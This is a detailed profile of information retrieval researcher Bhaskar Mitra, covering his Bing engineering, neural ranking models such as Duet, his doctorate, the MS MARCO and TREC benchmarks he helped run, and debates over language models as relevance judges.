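# Bhaskar Mitra: from Bing search engineering to Microsoft Research Montréal and independent research

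## Career path and early work on Bing search

Bhaskar Mitra is a computer scientist in Montréal who works on information retrieval (IR), the field of designing and testing systems for finding information, such as search engines and recommender systems. He worked at Microsoft from 2006 to 2025, spending most of those years on its web search engine, Bing, and now works independently. He holds a doctorate from University College London and is secretary of SIGIR, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on IR. On his website, Mitra says he builds machine learning models and benchmarks for IR and studies how information access technologies affect society.

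Mitra began his career in fairly ordinary product engineering, building search systems that select the few documents, out of billions, that people see. He has since become a critic of the companies that own such systems. In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, Mitra (2026) describes the dominant search and recommendation platforms as infrastructures for surveillance and for harvesting attention, and warns that concentrated control leaves them open to capture by authoritarian governments and private actors. He extends this argument to language models, where he thinks research on aligning a model with human values is cut off from the question of who has the power to choose those values.

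### What a search engine does with a query

Before it receives a query, a web search engine copies pages from the web and builds an inverted index, a table that lists the documents containing each word. When a query arrives, the engine uses the index to find a set of candidates. This step, called candidate retrieval, is fast even with billions of documents because the engine can skip those that share no words with the query. A ranking model then scores each candidate against the query, and the engine sorts the candidates by score. The score draws on many features, or signals, such as how often the query's words occur in the page's title and how many other sites link to the page. By the time of *Web Search Relevance Ranking* (2009), a Microsoft publication, commercial engines were combining hundreds of signals.

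Engineers who change the ranking model need to know whether the change helped. They can collect relevance judgments, which are labels saying how well a document answers a query, and check whether the new model ranks the well-labelled documents higher. They can also study the logs to see what users chose. Logs are plentiful and cost little to collect, but they record only choices among the items the engine showed, in the order it showed them. Mitra encountered this problem in his first published studies.

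### Posts and places, 2002–2022

Mitra studied for his bachelor's degree in computer science at Visvesvaraya Technological University in Belgaum, India, from 2002 to 2006, and interned at Hewlett-Packard and Amazon during that time. He joined Microsoft in 2006 and moved in 2007 to Live Search, which Microsoft later renamed Bing. Most of the dates below come from Mitra's curriculum vitae of June 2025, and the move to Live Search is described in IVADO's *Bhaskar Mitra*, a profile on the Montréal AI consortium's website.

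| Years | Country | Part of Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | India | Live Search, later Bing, from 2007 |
| 2010–2013 | USA | Bing |
| 2013–2018 | UK | Bing |
| 2018–2022 | Canada | Bing |
| 2022–2025 | Canada | Microsoft Research |

Other documents are consistent with these dates where they overlap. A July 2011 patent application places him in Washington State, and his 2014 papers place him in Cambridge, England. His curriculum vitae lists one job title, Principal Applied Scientist, for all sixteen years to 2022. This was presumably his final title, since he joined Microsoft as a new graduate.

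Mitra worked for Bing, a product organisation, and did not join Microsoft Research, the company's research division, until 2022. Gemmell and Chandra, in *Bing Technology Transfer*, describe the division and the Bing product teams as collaborators, with technology passing from research into the product. In Montréal, Mitra worked in the division's laboratory while still belonging to Bing. An IVADO profile from his doctoral years lists him as "Principal Applied Scientist at Bing in the Microsoft Research Montreal lab." His affiliation in Cambridge is less clear on paper. Microsoft also has a research laboratory there, and the 2014 papers list all four authors under "Microsoft, Cambridge, UK", without separating Bing staff from laboratory staff.

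He moved to Microsoft Research in 2022 as a Principal Researcher. A later official profile, Microsoft Research's *Bhaskar Mitra*, lists 15 years at Bing before the move, which fits a start in 2007. However, Microsoft also lists him as "Principal Researcher" on the page of an applied science team in Bing's development group, possibly because the website updated his title there after he had moved.

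Mitra's first papers date from eight years after his degree. That is not odd for an engineer whose job was to improve a product, though it would be a slow start for a career researcher.

### Product work

The best documented piece of that engineering is US Patent 8,788,436, which Mitra shares with three colleagues in Hyderabad. *Utilization of Features Extracted from Structured Documents to Improve Search Relevance* (Mehta, Nagaralu and colleagues, 2013) relies on the fact that many websites build their pages from a template. A retailer's site, for example, shows the number of customer reviews in the same place on every product page, and a video site does the same with the number of views. A program can learn that location from examples, a technique called wrapper induction, and then extract the number from every page of the site. A regression tree learns how important a given value is, and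 the search engine's main ranking model uses the resulting score as one more feature.

If two product pages match the query "camera", the page whose camera has more positive reviews can now appear first. The inventors propose using view counts on video pages and the number of contacts on social network profiles the same way. Under the patent's first claim, a page's position does not depend on any correlation between the text of the query and the value of such a feature.

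Mehta and colleagues argue that such refinements matter commercially because search engines depend on advertising, and users who do not quickly see a good result give up, rephrase the query or try another engine. A signal of this sort also favours whatever is already popular, a drawback that the camera example does not show. A video that moves up the list because of its views will collect more of them. Mitra returned to this problem a decade later as co-author of a 2022 paper on popularity bias in recommender systems.

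A version of the patented method may have reached users, since Mitra lists "approaches to extract relevance signals from the structured web" among the improvements he shipped for Bing. The patent alone does not show that the method was used. He also lists techniques for raising search quality in international markets as part of Microsoft's 2010 search alliance with Yahoo, under which Microsoft's engine supplied the results on Yahoo's search pages. He gives no figures for either improvement.

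Mitra says that an internal white paper of his became the basis of Bing's first large-scale effort to shift its ranking systems towards deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He gives no date for the paper, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the shift would have happened without it. There is firmer evidence that he was close to the technology by 2014, when he was one of 34 authors of a technical report on the Computational Network Toolkit, Microsoft's software for building neural networks.

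### The auto-completion studies

Mitra's *Publications* page begins in 2014. Apart from that report, its earliest entries all concern query auto-completion, the list of suggested queries that appears as a user types. The subject suited someone moving from product work to publishing because Bing had the logs, and academic researchers had studied how to order the suggestions but had published little on how people use them.

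Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, sampled about 1.6 million queries from the first week of February 2014. They counted a use of auto-completion only when someone submitted a suggested query, so copying a spelling from the list did not count. People used the suggestions most often after typing slightly more than half of the query. About 38% of uses came just after the last letter of a word, and almost 15% more came after the following space. Use rose with the keyboard distance between the last letter typed and the next one needed, up to four keys. It also peaked around the rarest letter sequences in a query, which the researchers took as a sign of difficult spelling.

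Bing users chose the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. Bing may have been good at putting the right suggestion first, or users may have chosen the first suggestion because of its position. Both explanations fit the log data equally well, and Mitra and colleagues left the question open.

Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues answered the question later the same year in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*. They recorded the gaze of 25 people as each did 14 search tasks, such as finding the height of Machu Picchu. For about half of the tasks, participants saw the suggestions in the search engine's normal order. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the list. If people were looking for the best suggestion, their eyes should have travelled further down a shuffled list.

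Shuffling the suggestions hardly changed participants' behavior, because they paid attention to a suggestion's position regardless of what was there. They looked at the top suggestion for 555 milliseconds on average in the normal order and 524 in the shuffled order, compared with 24 for the lowest suggestion in the normal order. They picked the top suggestion in 16.3% of cases with the normal list and 16.9% with the shuffled list. None of them noticed any difference between the two conditions. The 12 participants who mostly typed without looking down tended to watch the suggestions while typing, while four of those who watched their fingers largely ignored the list.

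Shuffling the suggestions may have led participants to submit worse queries. Hofmann and colleagues found that participants who opened any results opened an estimated 17% more pages per task after seeing shuffled suggestions (2.37 against 2.02). This finding is much weaker than the one about attention, because it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of fourteen outcomes tested. The estimated chance of using a suggestion fell from 29% to 19%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

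Both studies assumed that the system had suggestions to show, and the next one dealt with cases where it had none. The standard method at the time kept a table of past queries, looked up those that began with exactly the characters typed so far (the prefix), and showed the most popular ones. This method fails when the prefix is rare. Many people search for flights, but if too few of them have used the exact wording "cheapest flights from seattle to", no query in the table begins that way and the list stays empty, even though a place name should clearly follow.

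Mitra and Nick Craswell, a Bing colleague who became his most regular co-author, got round this in *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes* (2015) by counting the ends of queries as well. Their system split every past query into its possible endings and kept the most frequent ones. For example, "bank of america" yielded "america", "of america" and the whole phrase. Given a new prefix, the system took the last word, here "to", found popular endings that began with it, such as "to dc" or "to bermuda", and completed the prefix with them. This produced full queries that perhaps nobody had typed before. A ranking model then ordered these synthetic suggestions together with any ordinary ones.

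The model used two new kinds of feature. One added up how often the sequences of one to six words in a suggestion occurred in past queries. The other came from a neural network that turned the prefix and the ending each into a list of 128 numbers and measured how closely the lists matched.

Mitra and Craswell took real queries from the internet company AOL's 2006 logs and Bing's April 2015 logs, cut them short, and checked where the full query appeared in the list of suggestions. First place scored 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, with 0 if the query was missing from the top eight. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). On the AOL data, the popularity method reached 0.1446 and the best version of the new system 0.2453, a gain of 69.6%. On Bing's data the gain was 55.3%; the absolute scores were proprietary.

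Most of the average improvement came from prefixes that did not occur in the earlier logs, for which the score rose from zero to 0.18. These made up about half of the AOL test cases and account for nearly nine-tenths of the total gain. The score rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for frequent prefixes and from 0.29 to 0.33 for rare ones. The two had set out to improve suggestions for unseen prefixes, so the result is a real success, but it does not mean that the typical Bing user would have seen suggestions 50% better. The test also left out prefixes without at least one complete word, which the popularity method already handled well. *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) presents the earlier paper as the extension of the popularity method to rare and unseen prefixes.

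The neural network added surprisingly little to the word-sequence counts. The system gained 68.7% on the AOL data with the counts alone and 69.6% with both. It gained 55.4% with the network alone and 45.5% with neither. The network also made mistakes that a person would not. It had learned that an airport is a place one can fly to, and its seventh suggestion for the Seattle prefix was "cheapest flights from seattle to airport". Mitra and Craswell did not measure how often their system produced such nonsense or how users would react to it, and left both to a later user study.

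## Neural ranking models and the doctorate at University College London

The auto-completion network compared a prefix with an ending by turning each into a list of numbers. Between 2016 and 2019, Mitra and his colleagues applied the same technique to ranking documents, the main task of a search engine. This work on neural ranking, in which neural networks learn from data how queries and documents match, became the core of his doctorate.

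### Why counting words is not enough

A search engine that only counts matching words will miss good pages that use different words from the query. For the query "Australia", it ignores useful evidence such as the words "Sydney" and "koala". It will also accept pages that contain the right word but are about something else. Mitra, with a group that included Eric Nalisnick of the University of California, Irvine, compared two Wikipedia passages that a word count cannot tell apart because each contains "Albuquerque" once. One describes the city and its population, while the other recounts how Microsoft's founders demonstrated a piece of software there in 1975.

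Exact matches still matter, however. Someone who types the television model number "SC32MN17" wants pages with that string, and a network whose training data lacked the string has learned nothing about it. The standard word-counting formula, BM25, finds such pages easily. It raises a document's score each time a query word occurs, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for document length. BM25 needs almost no training data, and in the mid-2010s several neural models ranked documents worse than it did.

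### The dual embedding space model

In *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016) started from word2vec, a popular program for learning word vectors, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The version they chose hides one word at a time in a text and learns to predict it from its neighbours. It gives every word an input vector, used when the word is a neighbour, and an output vector, used when it is the hidden word. Most people threw the output vectors away, but Mitra and colleagues kept both sets. They trained the program on about 619 million Bing queries from one week in August 2014, which gave them vectors of 200 numbers for 2.7 million words.

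The two sets of vectors capture different relationships. The input vectors closest to that of "yale" belong to words of the same kind, such as "harvard", "nyu" and "cornell". The output vectors closest to the input vector of "yale" belong to words that tend to occur alongside it, such as "faculty", "alumni" and "orientation". The second relationship is more useful for search, because a page about Yale is likely to mention its faculty and alumni but need not mention Cornell.

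The model therefore uses input vectors for the query and output vectors for the document:

score(Q, D) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ cos(q_in, D_out)

Here |Q| is the number of words in the query, q_in is the input vector of one query word, and the sum runs over the query words. D_out is the average of the output vectors of the document's words, after each vector is scaled to the same length. The cosine is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. A search engine can compute D_out for every page in advance, so the model adds little work when a query arrives.

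To test the model, Mitra and colleagues took 7,741 Bing queries and had people rate the pages Bing returned. They scored each ranking by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). This measure takes a value based on each page's rating, divides it by log₂(position + 1) so that lower places count for less, and gives the sum as a percentage of what the ideal order would score. Over the top ten results, BM25 scored 44.8 and the new model 47.9. The gap was wider in a second test that used clicks as the judgments, with BM25 at 49.3 and the new model at 55.8. Vectors from queries also worked better than vectors from the text of web pages, perhaps because people leave unimportant words out of queries.

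Bing had already filtered all of these candidates, so they were at least roughly on topic. The result was very different when every document in the test collection was a candidate for every query. BM25 then scored 37.5 and the new model scored 0.8.

An example with the query "cambridge" suggests why. The model gave a passage about Cambridge a score of −0.062 and a passage about Oxford almost the same score, −0.070, although the Oxford passage never contains the word "Cambridge". A passage about giraffes in which "cambridge" replaced "giraffe" scored lower, at −0.094. Whether the query word appears has little effect on the score, so inserting it into an unrelated passage doesn't help much. But for the same reason, in a collection of thousands of documents, many about similar subjects can score nearly as high as the ones the user asked for.

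Mitra and colleagues addressed this by taking a weighted average of the new score and BM25. They describe this as an effective solution, but on the full collection the mixture scored 37.9, a statistically significant gain of less than 1% over BM25 alone. In the easier test on Bing's own results, the best setting gave BM25 no weight. The vectors were therefore good for sorting a short list of plausible pages but of little use for finding those pages.

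### Duet

In *Learning to Match Using Local and Distributed Representations of Text*, Mitra, Diaz and Craswell (2016) trained a network for exact matches and a network for learned meaning together as parts of a single model, rather than taking a weighted average of two finished scores. They called the model Duet and presented it at the World Wide Web conference in 2017. Jiafeng Guo and colleagues had argued in 2016 that search differs from other language tasks and that search models should concentrate on exact matching. Duet was based on the hypothesis that both exact matches and learned meaning were necessary.

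The exact-match network takes as input a grid that pairs each of the first ten words of the query with each of the first 1,000 words of the document. Each cell holds a 1 if the two words are identical and a 0 otherwise, so the grid does not record which word matched. From many such grids, the network can learn, for instance, that matches close together or near the start of a document suggest that the document is relevant.

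The other network breaks words into short sequences of letters and keeps the 2,000 most common sequences. It turns the query into one vector of 300 numbers and the document into 899 such vectors, each for a different, overlapping stretch of text. It then multiplies the query's vector, number by number, with each of the document's vectors, and further layers reduce the products to a single score. Keeping the stretches apart allows the network to treat a match in the opening paragraph differently from one at the end. Duet's final score is the sum:

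Duet(Q, D) = exact-match score + learned-meaning score

Mitra and colleagues compared the two scores on a passage about the American presidency, using the query "united states president" and removing one word from the passage at a time. The exact-match score changed only when they removed a query word, while the other score also dropped when they removed "Obama" or "federal".

The training data consisted of 199,753 examples built from Bing queries from 2012 to 2014. Each example paired one document that human judges had rated good or excellent with four that they had rated lower, and training pushed the better document's score above the others. Using these lower-rated documents worked better than picking four at random from the collection. Random documents are usually easy to rule out, whereas a ranking model has to rank documents that all look plausible.

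Duet was then tested on two samples of later queries. The first included queries in proportion to how often people searched for them. Judging by its size and dates, it seems to be the sample of 7,741 queries from the earlier study. The second gave every distinct query an equal chance of selection. The table gives NDCG for the first result and for the top ten.

| Model | Real searches, first result | Real searches, top ten | Distinct queries, first result | Distinct queries, top ten |
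|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 24.2 | 45.5 | 34.9 | 63.3 |
| Exact-match network alone | 24.6 | 45.1 | 35.0 | 64.4 |
| Learned-meaning network alone | 28.6 | 50.5 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Duet | 32.2 | 53.0 | 37.8 | 66.4 |

Duet beat each of its halves on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. On real searches it gained 2.5 points over the learned-meaning network and 7.9 over the exact-match network in the top ten. On distinct queries the gains were only 1.5 and 2.0 points. (Scores are higher across the board in that sample partly because it had about 11 documents per query, so most of them made the top ten in any order.)

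The learned-meaning network did much better on popular queries than on rare ones. Mitra and colleagues attributed this to the richer training data for common words. Repetition may also have helped, since 14% of the queries in the first sample had occurred in training, against 0.04% in the second. Guo's exact-matching model showed the opposite pattern. It was the strongest competing model on distinct queries, scoring 65.1, but fell slightly below BM25 on real searches. The two approaches suited different queries. A search for "pekarovic land company" needs the exact name, while a good answer to "what channel are the seahawks on today" may contain "ESPN" and neither "channel" nor "today".

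Duet also needed a lot of training data, and its results were still improving as the training set grew. Few researchers outside a search company had anything comparable until Microsoft released MS MARCO, a public collection of Bing questions and answer passages. Mitra and Craswell adapted Duet to it in 2019. The revised model reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.243 over the first ten results, compared with 0.165 for BM25. One of the changes was to weight each match in the grid by the rarity of the word, as BM25 does. Without it, the score fell to 0.163, just below BM25. The weighting mattered because the questions in MS MARCO are long and full of common words, and the original grid treated a match on "what" the same as a match on a surname.

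### Scoring one query word at a time

Large search engines receive tens of thousands of queries per second, so they ran slow deep networks only on pages that a faster method such as BM25 had found. If the faster method missed a page, the network could not recover it.

BM25 is fast because it scores each query word separately and adds up the results. An engine can compute the score of every word for every document beforehand and store it in the inverted index. Mitra, Craswell and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Query Term Independence Assumption for Efficient Retrieval and Ranking*, asked what would happen if a neural network had to work the same way. They gave it one query word and the whole document at a time, and defined the document's score as the sum:

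S(q, d) = Σ φ(t, d)

where φ(t, d) is the network's score for document d and the single word t, and the sum runs over the words of the query.

Suppose an index holds the following scores, invented for illustration. Page A describes where penguins live, page B describes what they eat, and page C gives advice on losing weight and mentions a penguin once.

| Query word | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
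| penguin | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| diet | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| **Sum for "penguin diet"** | **2.3** | **3.0** | **2.2** |

When someone types "penguin diet", the engine looks up six numbers, makes three additions and puts page B first, without running the network. If the next person types "penguin habitat", the scores for "penguin" are already there. The advantage over BM25 is that a network that receives the whole page can give "penguin" a high score because the page also mentions colonies and krill, whereas BM25 would only count the word's occurrences.

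The drawback is that the network never processes the whole query at once. Word order doesn't affect the sum, so "flights from paris to rome" and "flights from rome to paris" produce identical rankings. Mitra and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy and measured it on MS MARCO by retraining three networks under the new rule. Duet's average MRR rose from 0.239 to 0.244, and that of CKNRM, a network that compares short phrases, fell from 0.223 to 0.222. Neither change was statistically significant. The score of BERT, a much larger language model from Google, fell from 0.356 to 0.333, a significant loss of about 6%, though it stayed far ahead of the others. The team trained BERT only once under each rule because training took so long, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between training runs.

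The result for Duet and CKNRM may mean that the relations between query words matter little for this task. Mitra and colleagues raised another possibility, that these networks had never made good use of those relations and so had nothing to lose by ignoring them. BERT's loss favours this second explanation, since it suggests that the full query contained something a stronger model could use.

They also tested the method on searching a whole collection, its intended use, with a sample of 395 queries and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. BM25 placed 80% of the relevant passages among its first 1,000 results, and the one-word-at-a-time version of Duet placed 85% there. That version's MRR was 0.218, compared with 0.169 for BM25. In his thesis, Mitra reports that the usual two-stage arrangement, in which BM25 chooses candidates and the ordinary Duet reorders them, reached 0.212, so a single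 pass over stored scores did at least as well.

To keep the index to a manageable size, however, Mitra and colleagues stored a score only if the passage contained the word and no more than 5% of all passages did. The method therefore improved the scoring of passages with matching words but still could not retrieve a passage that shared no words with the query, so the original problem of differing vocabulary remained, at least in this first stage. They also gave no timings. Their case for speed rests on the structure of the calculation and is convincing as far as it goes, because looking up and adding numbers plainly takes less computation than running a deep network.

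### The doctorate

While still a ranking engineer, Mitra asked Craswell if he could join his applied science team in Cambridge to learn how research was done. He moved there in the summer of 2013 and, by his own account, knew little about what it took to publish a paper. Emine Yilmaz of University College London later encouraged him to take a doctorate and became his supervisor. He was apprehensive about studying part-time while working full-time, but he began in 2016 and finished in 2021, studying remotely for the last year. The university paid for the full course with a Dean's Prize scholarship, according to his curriculum vitae.

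Mitra's thesis, *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020), appeared online in December 2020, and its final version is dated 19 March 2021. The chapter on effectiveness, meaning the quality of the results, covers Duet. The chapter on efficiency, meaning speed, covers scoring query words independently. "Exposure-aware" refers to methods for sharing users' attention more fairly among the items in a ranking. Further chapters cover auto-completion and benchmarks. The dual embedding space model, which dates from February 2016, has no chapter of its own, but it appears in the background material and as a baseline for Duet.

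Mitra states in the thesis that he did the research while employed at Bing and that many of its questions came from building a large search engine. The work reflects this, since Bing supplied the queries, clicks and paid judges for the first two models, and all three show a concern with speed. The reliance on Bing also limits what outsiders can check, because the original training set for Duet was never public, and this makes the later tests on MS MARCO valuable.

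Mitra claims that Duet was the first model to demonstrate the usefulness of deep representation learning for document ranking. The 2016 paper was more cautious, saying that learning from relevance labels on the full text of documents had "not been done often" and citing earlier deep networks that matched queries with page titles. Two of those networks, retrained on full documents, also beat BM25 on real searches in the Duet experiments, scoring 48.2 each. Duet clearly outperformed both, but it was the first only under a narrow definition.

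### Craswell and the Neu-IR workshops

Craswell was Mitra's manager and mentor as well as his co-author, and he worked on all three models. To explain the new field to others, the two posted a tutorial, *Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017), and followed it in December 2018 with a 126-page monograph, *An Introduction to Neural Information Retrieval* (Mitra and Craswell, 2018). The monograph starts with the basics of text retrieval and works up through word vectors to deep networks. Its central distinction is between older machine learning for ranking, which combined features that engineers had designed by hand, and newer models, which learn from raw text and need far more data. The first three chapters of the thesis come from this book. Mitra and Craswell were still publishing together in 2025.

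In 2016 they organised Neu-IR (pronounced "new IR"), a workshop on neural methods at the annual SIGIR conference, with Bruce Croft of the University of Massachusetts, Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Jiafeng Guo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guo and Croft had co-authored the exact-matching model that Duet was competing against, so the organisers did not all agree on where the field should go.

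The workshop took place in Pisa on 21 July 2016. Craswell, Croft and colleagues write in *Report on the SIGIR 2016 Workshop on Neural Information Retrieval (Neu-IR)* that it was meant as a place to present early results, compare software and discuss the main difficulties. It received 27 submissions and accepted 19 papers, eight of them on word vectors and ten on deep networks, according to Microsoft's *Neu-IR* (2016). Mitra opened the day, and Tomas Mikolov, who had led the development of word2vec, gave the keynote. The Duet paper, posted three months later, cites the workshop for the observation that deep networks had so far achieved rather limited success in ranking documents. The same five people ran a second workshop in August 2017 and edited a journal issue on the subject.

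By Mitra's count, about 8% of the papers at the SIGIR conference involved neural methods in 2016 and about 79% in 2020. He credits part of the change to the workshops, tutorials and public datasets he helped create. These probably helped, particularly the datasets, but neural networks were taking over language research in those years, and search would almost certainly have adopted them anyway.

Mitra's Duet models were near the front of the field for about two years before other neural models overtook them. On the hidden test questions of MS MARCO, eight Duet networks combined scored 0.253, while BERT scored 0.359. BERT had learned from a huge body of general text before being trained to rank, an advantage that no model designed only for search could match.

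At the end of the thesis, Mitra wrote that a model that memorises facts resembles a library and goes out of date when, for example, a country changes its prime minister. He suggested a model that would behave more like a librarian and read the relevant documents afresh for each query. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents fetched by a search system, is close to that idea. In September 2025, Mitra spoke in Germany at a research seminar on whether retrieval-augmented generation was the future of search.

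## Shared benchmarks and offices in the research community

Mitra built ranking models on private Bing data. He also helped create public datasets and shared benchmarks, which have probably influenced information retrieval research more than the models did.

### How a test collection is made

A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, which are the expensive part. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference run by the US standards institute NIST, reduces the number of documents to judge by pooling. Each team submits its system's rankings, NIST merges the top few documents from every ranking into a pool, and the person who wrote the query judges the pooled documents. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Even so, judging for a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to Ian Soboroff of NIST in *Don't Use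 LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024).

Once a collection is public, any researcher can easily test an idea on it and compare scores with everyone else. This gives its builders a good deal of influence, because researchers study the kinds of query it contains, train models on its labels and drop ideas that lower the score. A new system loses points for finding good documents that nobody judged, so its inventors may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

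### MS MARCO

MS MARCO began in 2016 as a test for question-answering programs, with 100,000 real questions from Bing's logs. The first paper about it had seven authors, not including Mitra. He was one of 15 on the expanded version, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues' *MS MARCO* (2016), which covers the dataset's growth to 1,010,916 questions in 2018.

To build the dataset, Microsoft used a classifier to pick out questions from the logs. Bing found web pages for each question, and software extracted about ten passages from them. A human editor read the passages, wrote an answer and marked the passages that supported it. The questions kept the users' own wording, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". For SQuAD, a well-known competing dataset with about 108,000 questions, people wrote each question after seeing the answer in a text.

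In October 2018 the team released data for a ranking task that Mitra helped to organise. They combined all the passages into one collection of 8.8 million and treated those that editors had marked as relevant. For each question, a system had to rank 1,000 passages found by BM25. Outside researchers now had about 500,000 training queries, more than Duet had used. A public leaderboard ranked their systems on questions whose labels stayed secret. A second leaderboard, for whole web pages, opened in August 2020.

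The labels are incomplete, however. Editors saw only the passages Bing had chosen and did not have to mark every good one. As a result, many questions have only one passage labeled relevant, and a system that ranks a different but equally good passage first gets no credit.

### The TREC Deep Learning Track

Mitra, Craswell, Emine Yilmaz and others ran the TREC Deep Learning Track from 2019 to 2023. It used MS MARCO's training data but judged the results much more thoroughly. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the first year, when 15 groups submitted 75 runs (a run is one system's rankings for all the test queries). Teams received 200 new queries and had to rank either 3.2 million web pages or the 8.8 million passages. The test labels did not exist until every team had submitted, so nobody could tune a system to them.

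NIST's assessors first judged the top ten results from every run on a four-point scale from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. A program then learned from their judgments and proposed another 100 documents likely to be relevant. If a large share of the judged documents were relevant, the assessors kept going, because many more were probably missing. They dropped queries that had fewer than three relevant documents or too many to find. This left 43 queries for each task, with an average of 378 judged documents per query in the web page task.

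The table gives the best score in each category over the top ten results, using NDCG, the measure from the Duet experiments.

| Type of system | Web pages | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, such as BM25 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Neural, without a pretrained language model | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Neural, with a pretrained language model such as BERT | 72.6 | 76.5 |

The best language-model run beat the best traditional run by 29.4% on web pages and 37.4% on passages. It scored higher on 36 of the 43 web page queries. Microsoft's Duet run scored 53.3 on web pages, below three of the traditional runs.

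Some earlier studies had doubted that neural models beat well-tuned traditional ones. Craswell and colleagues suggested that their results differed because the training data was large and neural runs had contributed to the pools of documents to be judged. The second reason matters because a pool built only from word-matching systems would leave unjudged many of the documents that neural systems retrieved. Craswell and colleagues still wanted more rounds of blind testing before calling the result general. Systems ranked in a broadly similar order under NIST's labels and MS MARCO's sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse labels were good enough to tell strong systems from weak ones.

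### Leaderboard records and leaks

Strong systems are hard to tell apart on a benchmark. Ten systems in turn took first place on the MS MARCO web page leaderboard between August 2020 and February 2021. *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2021), which Mitra co-wrote, tested whether each new record was a real improvement on the first. The second, third and fourth were not significantly better. The fifth was, but its mean reciprocal rank was 0.024 higher than the first, a surprisingly large gap to need for significance in a test with 5,793 queries.

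Lin and colleagues traced the problem to the measure, which combines whether a system finds the right page with how high it ranks that page. The tenth system found the right page in its top 100 for more queries than the ninth did, but when both found it, the ninth ranked it higher, at an average position of 5.2 against 5.8. The researchers proposed reporting the two results separately and counting a system as better if it significantly improved one without significantly harming the other. This approach works only when each query has exactly one relevant document.

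A leaderboard can also reveal its hidden answers. A team could change its ranking for one query, submit again and learn from the new score whether it had guessed the right page. Repeated submissions would also let a team tune its system to the test by trial and error. The organisers kept the test labels private and deliberately distorted the published scores, which made the labels harder to reconstruct by simple methods without changing the order of the systems. The same five researchers described the leaderboards' design in a 2022 SIGIR paper, *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, which Mitra lists among his publications. TREC's single blind submission prevents both problems, but it gives a team only one test a year.

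### Tip-of-the-tongue searches

Since 2023 Mitra has also helped run a TREC track on tip-of-the-tongue searches, in which people look for something they have come across before but cannot name. Someone might remember a film's final scene and roughly when they saw it, but not the title or any of the actors. Mitra expects progress on these searches to help with other memory aids, such as finding an old email. The task is also part of NTCIR-19, the latest round of a Japanese counterpart to TREC, which meets on December 8–10, 2026.

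### Language models as relevance judges

All of these tests depend on people reading documents. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Thomas, Spielman, Craswell and Mitra asked whether a language model could do the reading instead. The paper appeared at SIGIR in 2024.

They took 3,000 query-document pairs from a 2004 TREC collection, 1,000 for each of the three grades that trained assessors had given, and had GPT-4 grade them again. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the prompt. Two groups of trained human assessors had reached 0.52 in an earlier study.

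Asking GPT-4 to grade a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, and asking it to imitate five judges lowered kappa by 0.13. Paraphrases of the best prompt produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, and their wording did not indicate which would do best.

The mix of documents also affects how often assessors agree when GPT-4 calls a document relevant. With the best prompt, they had accepted 94% of these documents, but two-thirds of the sample was relevant, compared with about 6% of the full set of judgments. At the same error rates, they would have accepted only about a third in the full set.

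Such errors can partly cancel out when researchers average over many queries to compare systems. GPT-4's labels ranked 110 TREC runs in much the same order as human labels did, with the same top three. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the measure. On another dataset, rankings based on different human assessors' labels had a tau of 0.94.

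At Bing, Thomas and colleagues had a better standard of comparison, because real searchers had rated results for their own queries. On about 2.5 million pairs of these results, the model was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, compared with 24% for Microsoft employees. The model cost a twentieth as much as the crowd workers. Bing had used model labels for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers. Retraining parts of its ranking system on the model labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step, though outsiders cannot check any of these figures.

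Critics object that a language model in this role may be marking its own work. Guglielmo Faggioli, Laura Dietz, Charles Clarke and others raised the problem in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). Soboroff argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching, so a model that supplies the relevance judgments is itself a search system. A better system would lose points for finding relevant documents that the model had missed or misjudged. Soboroff accepts that human judges impose a similar limit, but human judgment is the standard that search engines are meant to reach. He first made this case in a keynote at a 2024 SIGIR workshop that Mitra co-organised.

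Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested the objection on 75 runs from TREC 2024. They used labels from UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. These labels ranked the systems much as the human labels did overall, with a tau of 0.89, but tau was only 0.51 among the top 20. Clarke's team had entered a run that used GPT-4o to grade and order its results, a design meant to exploit a model judge. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

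Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40, but this is weak evidence because five systems make only ten pairs and the assessors had judged 27 queries. The inflated scores are more convincing, as twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. The reordering did improve the systems' scores on human labels, so UMBRELA was a good ranker even though it could no longer measure the systems that used it.

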